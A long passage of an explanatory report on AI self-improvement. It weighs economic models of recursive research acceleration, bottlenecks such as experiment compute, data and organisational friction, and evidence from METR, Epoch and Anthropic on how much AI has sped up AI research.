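To compare the rule with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three quantities whose product must exceed 1: the return to research, the gain in ability from better algorithms, and the gain in research effort from more capable AI. They measure ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI).

They set the return to research at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The assumption about effort is based on staff numbers at leading laboratories, which have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year. They estimate the gain in ability from how the ECI rises with training compute across models, which is about 4.5 points for each doubling, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

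If the return to research is 1, research effort must double every time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate steady. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 index points, so those points must be enough to double research effort. The threshold is therefore about a 15 percent increase in research effort per point, compounded continuously. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this reckoning Anthropic would have reached the threshold if the newer model had made the company's research at least 15 percent more productive.

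The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly established that AI made software engineers faster. By April 2026, staff Anthropic surveyed for its report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

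Even 9 percent may be too high. It relies on staff's own estimates of a fourfold productivity gain, which the authors think is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be about 4 percent. Human work is only one input to research, so making people four times as fast at their tasks doesn't make research four times as fast. The calculation also combines a productivity figure from a survey about one model with the index score of another.

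However, 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful, and the current return could be well above it. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight of the 16 points, the return over those points would have been 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues have no data that would show whether this happened, but they think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

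The threshold itself is just as uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from 2.5-fold a year, for the main training run of the largest models, to tenfold a year for all improvements together. If research effort still triples each year and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the threshold moves a long way:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point | Total gain needed over 16 points |
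|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3-fold |

In the last row, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they didn't know what share of research spending it made up.

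In a research note from METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and present it as a first draft. They consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and it is also the one AI companies are best placed to measure. The paper asks these companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast efficiency is growing. It also asks how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems, the last of which has no public figures. It further asks for the share of technical advances that AI produced, and for randomised trials of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' output. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

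### Why the threshold is hard to see

Watching whether AI progress speeds up, instead of making these measurements, could mislead in both directions, as Burtsev (2026) explains in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. His model has a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. It is the strength of the feedback from AI to research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and when it is below 1, the improvement's effects die away.

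Burtsev counts only the feedback that makes it through the development process. An AI system's excellent ideas add nothing to the loop if they fail review, wait months for an experiment or never reach the next model. But a laboratory that still employs many people can have strong feedback if it evaluates and adopts AI's contributions efficiently.

Burtsev's threshold is the same as that of Cunningham and colleagues if one measures ability by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. Loops of 0.4 and 0.5 give a reproduction number of 0.83, and loops of 0.4 and 0.7 give 1.17. Burtsev adds the delay between an improvement and the better research it leads to. Suppose efficiency triples every year, the delay is six months, and a lucky discovery puts a laboratory 1 percent ahead of its trend. By Burtsev's equation, the lead a year later is about 1.08 percent if the loop is past the threshold and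 about 0.92 percent if it isn't. No existing benchmark could detect the difference, so a company could cross the threshold and see nothing unusual for some time.

The delay also limits how fast the gains can grow. However much a company spends on research, an improvement can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, for example, a lead can at best double every six months. Faster growth would require a shorter cycle or stronger feedback.

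Fast progress doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. More money, chips and researchers speed up discovery, but they also use up the easy discoveries sooner. In Burtsev's basic model these two effects cancel, leaving the reproduction number unchanged. In one of his simulations the reproduction number stays below 1 throughout, yet feedback brings forward an illustrative human-level milestone by 2.7 years and a much higher one by 22 years. In another it rises slightly above 1 and drops back before the human-level milestone, without any obvious takeoff. Burtsev chose the settings to show different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts.

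Measuring one company might not show whether acceleration can sustain itself either, because laboratories learn from each other. Two laboratories might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's advances. Neither would sustain acceleration alone, but together they would have a reproduction number of 1.1. Improvements could spread between them through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs.

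A loop that passes the threshold can also fall back below it. In Burtsev's simulations, each research approach has a limit, and progress gets so hard near the limit that the reproduction number falls below 1 again. A new model design could raise the limit and start another burst. The best evidence of a self-amplifying loop would therefore be measurements across several generations of AI showing that each gain in research ability produces a larger gain in the next generation.

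### What automation would guarantee

The models suggest that fully automating AI research would probably cause a large jump in the pace of progress, but whether the pace then kept rising would depend on the returns to research. This is a weaker claim than Good's, which was that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once a machine could design better machines than people can.

The jump comes from the number of AI copies that could be run. Forethought estimates that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. These counts may overstate the gain at first. If an AI needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought roughly estimates that automation might cut the doubling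 time of AI efficiency from six months to one or two months.

Suppose that two laboratories fully automate their research, and that the first doubling of efficiency after automation takes a month in each. In the first laboratory, the return to research is 0.7, so each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before. Efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first ten months, but progress steadily slows. In the second, the return is 3, and the next doublings take 19 days, then 12, then fewer than 8, so only the second laboratory has an explosion.

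Good's defenders could reply that he was imagining a machine far beyond any human, and that returns measured on human researchers or today's AI are weak evidence of what such a machine could find. That is a fair reason not to rule out an explosion based on the 9 percent estimate. But it is also a reason not to be certain that one would happen, since nobody knows how hard the remaining discoveries would be for such a machine.

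## What could hold the loop back

AI research combines coding, experiments, data, long training runs and decisions about what to try next. Any part that AI can't speed up may slow the whole process, so sceptics have proposed several bottlenecks that could stop a software intelligence explosion even if AI becomes very good at some research tasks. None clearly rules out such an explosion. The most serious is a shortage of computing power for experiments, and the main attempt to measure its effect produced two opposite answers.

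### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose a researcher spends half of each day writing code and the other half reading, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. If AI makes coding instantaneous and changes nothing else, a day's work takes half a day, so output at most doubles. If coding becomes eight times as fast, output rises by a factor of only 1.78. The limit depends on the share of work that AI doesn't speed up. If that share were a tenth, output could rise at most tenfold. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

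The law assumes that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, questioned that assumption in a July 2026 note. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the proportions were fixed, people who divided their time sensibly would have had no use for that much code, since the rest of their work could at most have doubled. So either code can partly replace other work, or much of the new code was worth little.

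Kwa mostly took the first view. When code takes little effort to produce, a researcher might test five versions of an idea instead of working out in advance which is best. For people who used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, his simplest formula makes research output proportional to the square root of code output times the square root of everything else. Eight times the code with the same amount of everything else then multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.83.

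This result barely depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a rather poor substitute, researchers would have moved time away from coding, and the eightfold rise in code would mean that coding had become about 23 times as fast. The time saved would raise their output 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would now spend 95 percent of their time coding. A 4.2-fold speedup would then explain all the extra code, and output would be 3.07 times as high. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the estimate fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

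All these figures depend on the assumption that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one of the same kind, which is the weakest part of the argument. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Kwa's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the gain in researchers' output is then roughly twofold. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, some of them for fun. If AI code were 1.5 times as wordy and half of it were nearly worthless, the gain in output would be only about 1.6-fold.

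Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His formula leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

Research also depends on compute, so to turn this into a figure for research as a whole, Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It makes the pace of progress proportional to researchers' speed to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If compute is unchanged, researchers working 2.83 times as fast make progress 1.77 times as fast, and they would have to work 3.52 times as fast to double the pace. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had come well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

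Amdahl's law limits the gain from automating a given set of tasks. A self-improvement loop could keep automating more tasks, so the limit could rise.

### Doing more tasks, and doing them more cheaply

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) worked out how fast the limit would have to rise. Most earlier models treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

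His model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. The model holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

Efficiency can't replace capability, because the tasks that only people can do eventually hold everything up. However cheap AI labour becomes, total research can't exceed

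L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law, and automating half the tasks at most doubles research. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, automating half the tasks could raise it up to 5.9-fold.

Learning new tasks also can't make up for a lack of efficiency, because it only spreads the same amount of AI labour across more tasks. If a company employs 1,000 researchers and its chips can do the work of another 1,000, its total research effort can't exceed that of 2,000 people, even if AI learns to do every task.

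The conditions for an explosion use λ and β from Jones's equation, which stand for duplicated effort and for ideas getting harder to find. When the general level of AI technology rises by 1 percent, the work done per unit of compute rises by η percent, and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ percent. Both of these must hold:

- **Efficiency:** λη > β. AI labour gets cheaper quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.
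- **Capability:** λμ > (1 − σ)β. The human-only share of the work shrinks quickly enough to do the same. This is easier when other tasks can partly make up for the ones AI can't do.

Measuring the level of technology by efficiency itself sets η to 1 and reduces the efficiency condition to λ > β, Forethought's condition for an explosion after full automation. The capability condition replaces the assumption that AI already does everything. With λ at 0.7, β at 0.6 and σ at 0.61, η must be above 0.86 and μ above 0.33.

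Tadepalli rewrote each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1, then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in published research:

| | Ratio | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | λη/β | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | λμ/((1−σ)β) | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions | The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

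An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, since the ranges are wide and partly a matter of judgement.

The efficiency ratio compares growth in algorithmic efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. The two rates are so close that small changes in either matter. If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the ratio falls to 0.84. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

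The capability ratio looks safer, but it is based on little data. Tadepalli started from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46 percent of that growth to software. He then used the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. That estimate depends on only 15 tasks, each of which takes a person more than four hours. When he included tasks of one to four hours, the trend was much weaker, which alone would lower the ratio from 3.45 to about 1.4.

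In 80 percent of the simulations, efficiency is the tighter constraint. This would surprise anyone who expects human judgement to be the bottleneck, but it may partly reflect the kinds of task METR can test. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, and much research has neither.

The model has larger gaps too. It uses compute only to run AI workers, so the need for experiments and training runs can't slow research. It also never reaches full automation. If AI became better than the best people at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as a gain in efficiency. Leaving out experiments probably makes an explosion look easier than it is, while leaving out superhuman judgement may make it look harder.

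### Computing power for experiments

An AI workforce could produce far more ideas than a company has chips to test. Whether this stops an explosion depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, more labour can make up for a fixed amount of compute. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps the pace of research, however much labour there is.

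Epoch AI once took an estimate of how easily one input can replace another, an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, from American manufacturing, where the inputs are labour and capital. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculated that if the same figure applied to AI research, with labour and compute weighted equally, unlimited labour would make software progress at most about six times as fast as today. Ten times as much labour would make it only 2.4 times as fast.

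Factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity directly. They used 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, computing prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model gave an elasticity of 2.58. The other gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

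The versions differ in what they assume researchers need from compute. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. If any compute is as useful as any other, as one version assumes, this pattern suggests that compute easily replaces people, which is why that version's estimate is 2.58.

But the leading models also grew enormously. If researchers can learn only from experiments close to the size of those models, the relevant price is that of one such experiment, which rose faster than wages. For instance, if computing becomes ten times cheaper but the leading model needs a thousand times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs a hundred times as much. The companies kept paying for large experiments instead of replacing them with more staff. They would behave this way if staff could hardly replace experiments, which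 is why the figure is near zero.

If the elasticity is near zero and compute is fixed, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion depends only on the returns to research.

It is hard to choose between the two versions on this evidence. Adding the size of the leading models to the equation changed the answer completely, which shouldn't have happened if the version that gave 2.58 were right. But the other version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This meant that the number of full-size experiments a company had the compute to run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs in this version.

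The assumed ratio may also be wrong. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used new evidence that emerged after the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the stock market. They found that experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models use much of the compute that outsiders tend to associate with training. The higher estimate of the elasticity is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way.

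More than a year later, researchers were still relying on these numbers. Tadepalli cited both in October 2026 when he set the range for σ. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a model from November, assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of ability. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, called the evidence on compute mixed and asked for more data in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

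Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, so having many more researchers, or much faster ones, could speed it up substantially. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. With the manufacturing elasticity, cutting labour to a tenth would slow progress to about a quarter of its current pace, but even unlimited labour could speed it up at most about sixfold.

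A better reply is that AI might learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the resources needed for one full-size test. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain of this kind raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it, because the number of useful experiments is still fixed. The ceiling would keep rising only if AI kept getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small tests, but nobody knows how far this skill can improve, and some methods may show their value only at full size.

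### Data and training runs

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Developers have partly got around this in mathematics and coding, where models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. But in biology, feedback often has to come from slow and expensive laboratory work.

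Data may be less of an external limit than it seems. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a study he funded of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress in models' initial training than better designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate it artificially. An AI that was good at AI research could do that work too, although filtering can't supply facts that nobody has recorded.

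Growth in training compute matters too, because past efficiency gains may have depended on it. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed 2,700-fold, and everything else contributed only 2.6-fold. If only those other gains continued on a fixed stock of chips, Tadepalli's efficiency ratio would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07. The ratio is about 1.4 when based on the decline in compute needed to run models at a fixed level of performance, which is closer to what his model requires.

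Long training runs also limit how far the generation time can fall. Chan and colleagues put the longest runs at three months or more. Developers can keep improving a model after its main run, but there is no direct evidence of how much they can improve it this way.

### Friction and complexity

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert raises a broader objection in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter *Interconnects*. He agrees that AI models are becoming central to their own development, but he expects friction to reduce the gains so much that, in retrospect, progress will look more linear than exponential.

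One source of friction is that AI can automate too narrow a range of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. Lambert, who has worked on the later stages of training, says that more than 90 percent of the difficulty there is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, which developers must do without damaging the model's other abilities. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert recalls that during his doctorate, enthusiasts expected automatic search to take over the design of AI models, but it never changed his job.

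Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher with three or four agents gets much more done, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions, which adds to the duplicated effort in Jones's equation. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts this with manufacturing, where a second identical factory doubles the supply of goods.

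The remaining friction Lambert describes is political. Companies have to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, and he doubts they will let AI systems use it without supervision. He considers this a smaller obstacle than the others.

Lambert's account of these frictions draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen called this the "complexity brake." It is largely the same effect as ideas getting harder to find. Historical estimates of the return to research already include it to the extent that models were growing more complex at the time, so subtracting it again would count it twice. Lambert's argument requires complexity to increase faster than it has so far, and his examples don't show that it will.

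In a 2025 discussion at Interconnects, a reader who expected an explosion gave Lambert the main counterargument. The reader's claim was about AI that beats people at the whole job of research, including the messy parts, although AI that only writes code might well leave these frictions in place. If such research systems found efficiency gains that saved more compute than their experiments used, a company would have a strong reason to give them the compute. Lambert answered that he thought faster research came from compute and not from ability, so they partly disagreed about the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

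The friction from human supervision is the easiest to imagine disappearing, since it lasts only as long as people supervise the work. Lambert's point about similar copies is stronger because it would apply to AI managers too. He still thinks AI could soon be able to replace most remote workers in the everyday sense, and he expects socially destabilising changes within a few years.

### Whether AI research is like mathematics

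*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that the supposed barriers will fall much as they fell in mathematics. AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years in subjects where a computer can check the answers and AI can practise thousands of times. Patel thinks AI research is this kind of subject, because a laboratory can measure whether a new method makes training cheaper or a model more capable without a theory of why.

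Patel recalls that in 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. OpenAI also released hundreds of other results that October. These successes are strong evidence against the view that AI can only repeat what experts already know. Patel credits them largely to persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, which are also useful in AI research. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers had worked out important parts of it before a 2017 paper introduced it, and one of his friends in the field thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier.

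In August 2026, before the autumn results, Ord made the narrower argument in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proving statements is only part of mathematics, because someone first has to choose which ones are worth proving. There are more possible statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that proved each one in a microsecond would need a way to find the interesting ones. Ord saw very little evidence that AI could do this, or that it could open up new fields as the inventors of probability theory did. He also knew of no good test of the skill, which makes it hard to train.

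The autumn results don't contradict Ord, since people had posed the famous problems that AI solved. Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep questions. He adds that AI laboratories need such questions less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the understanding it gives, whereas a laboratory would welcome a long list of unexplained tricks that made training cheaper.

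This reply works well for choosing the research goal, because a laboratory can give an AI the goal of cheaper training. But the AI still has to choose which of countless possible changes to test, and wrong choices can use up scarce resources. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reported solutions or progress on 372 of those problems. A success rate of about 9 percent is excellent when a failed attempt uses only some inference compute, but it would be less impressive if each failure used up a large experiment. A computer can also check a formal proof conclusively, whereas a small experiment may give a misleading answer about a large model. Patel's analogy is therefore strongest where tests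 need little compute and give clear answers, and it doesn't remove the experimental bottleneck.

Another objection concerns what to measure. Cindy Wu, whom Patel answers in his later piece, argued that turning a vague aim into a measure that AI can improve without cheating is most of the work of building general AI. Patel suggests several measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also points out that real advances tend to be useful for other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for generating images. Lambert worries that better text prediction doesn't reliably make a model more useful. Patel and Lambert could both be right, since a collection of imperfect measures may be enough to improve AI's research ability even if they don't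 capture everything people want from AI.

Experience so far suggests that an AI's skill in one subject may not spread quickly to others. In Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson*, also from 2026, Patel recalls asking the mathematics educator three years earlier whether an AI that won Olympiad gold could do anything a person can. Sanderson predicted that the gold medal would be just another benchmark, and Patel now says he was right. The direct evidence on AI research is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, the kind of judgement that sceptics expect to remain human. But they also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

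Even if AI masters research as thoroughly as it has mastered proof, the speedup will depend on compute. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, quotes Patel's estimate that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because it would work about ten times as fast and never stop. If a laboratory's research labour rose 50-fold while its compute stayed the same, progress would be 8.6 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. With the manufacturing elasticity, it would be only 3.5 times as fast, and adding millions more automated researchers could not raise the speedup above about sixfold.

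## Whether AI research is already speeding up

AI research has probably sped up, at least at one leading company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. Less than six weeks earlier, the futurist Ramez Naam had found no sign of acceleration in the available data. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because METR had data that Naam lacked and because research can go twice as fast without being able to keep accelerating by itself.

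### Why a sceptic saw no acceleration

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a guest essay on Noahpinion, Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

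This gap is much wider than the one Cunningham and colleagues found. They calculate that a fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic leaves the loop too weak by a factor of about 1.8, and a twofold gain by a factor of about 3.6. Their method would give a factor of 5 to 10 only if AI had made research just 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Estimates of the distance to the threshold therefore depend heavily on how much AI helps researchers now, which outsiders could mostly only guess.

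Naam argues that keeping up the present pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, for example, a model gains about 4.5 points each time its training compute doubles. A developer relying on compute alone would have to quadruple it to gain 9 points, and quadruple it again to gain the next 9. Scores can therefore rise steadily while the compute used to reach them grows exponentially.

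He also suggests that companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace. In Jones's model, with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.6, research effort has to rise by 81 percent each time efficiency doubles to keep progress from slowing. AI could supply that whole increase, and outsiders would still see only steady progress. A steady trend is therefore poor evidence that AI isn't helping, but better evidence that its help wasn't yet strong enough to speed up progress, even at companies that kept adding staff and chips.

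Naam also argues that impressive increases in AI use bring sharply diminishing returns, and he considers OpenAI's data a sign of how weak the loop is. Such figures need careful interpretation. OpenAI announced in July that compute for its internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but its models did not start improving 100 times as fast.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four public measures of AI ability. It fitted several curves to each measure's history and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new type of model can speed up progress without any self-improvement loop, so this finding doesn't contradict Naam's main claim.

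Whether Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the same month, marked a change of pace is disputed, and the answer depends largely on which models it is compared with. The writer Benjamin Todd considered the question in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. A chart by Naam put the model on the existing trend for the whole industry, while on Anthropic's own index it seemed to represent about six months of progress in only 2.2 months. A reader of Todd's newsletter pointed out that both charts used the same scores from Anthropic. Naam had converted them to Epoch's scale so that he could compare the model with those of OpenAI and Google. A model can be a large advance for a company that had been behind and still be on trend for the industry.

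Revenue is another outside measure that can mislead. By Todd's figures, which leave out Google's Gemini, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased. It would have risen even if neither company's own growth had sped up.

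### What Anthropic reported about its own work

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, reports that Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Code per engineer rose eightfold, but the company conceded that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The extra code also created a new bottleneck, because people couldn't review it as fast as Claude could write it.

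Claude did best when someone else set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold gain. Anthropic warns against expecting a 52-fold gain in real training, since the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

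In a more open-ended test, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the performance gap they closed between a strong model with a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

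The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better than the researcher's poor choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. The results suggest that Claude's judgement is improving, but give little reason to think it had overtaken that of the staff.

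### How much faster staff think they are

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much AI helps them, and their estimates have risen quickly. A post by wunan on the forum LessWrong gives the figures for heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5. The later figures come from Anthropic's June report and from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which describes METR's findings.

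| Period | Model | Reported gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Median of 2-fold, average above 3-fold |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Median of 4-fold |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | About 6-fold |
| October 2026 | Most capable internal model | Average of about 12-fold |

These answers aren't directly comparable, because they come from different groups of people and the October figure is an average, which a few enthusiasts can pull far above the typical answer. Even in the first row, the average is more than 50% higher than the median.

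METR treated the twelvefold figure as very loose evidence. The October answers came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and few of them had probably thought hard about what they would have achieved without AI. The question was also about each person's own work. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping.

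METR already knew how wrong such estimates can be. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of METR's randomised trial from early 2025, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had increased it by 19 percent. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and new data that METR (2026) reported in February suggest that more recent ones do speed developers up. The trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

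In May 2026, METR (2026) raised similar objections to a survey in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

It is also unclear what a fourfold or twelvefold gain would mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a test for the earlier, fourfold figure. If AI made staff four times as productive in the fullest sense, Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI tools or with a workforce that had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings as well as coding. The post calls it very unlikely that AI was that useful.

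In May, METR (2026) described a survey with separate questions about speed and value, which were meant to avoid this confusion. Speed is the difference in how long a task takes, and value is what a worker's team or managers would find worthwhile. The two differ when people use AI for jobs that it does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. That is a very large gain in speed, but Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

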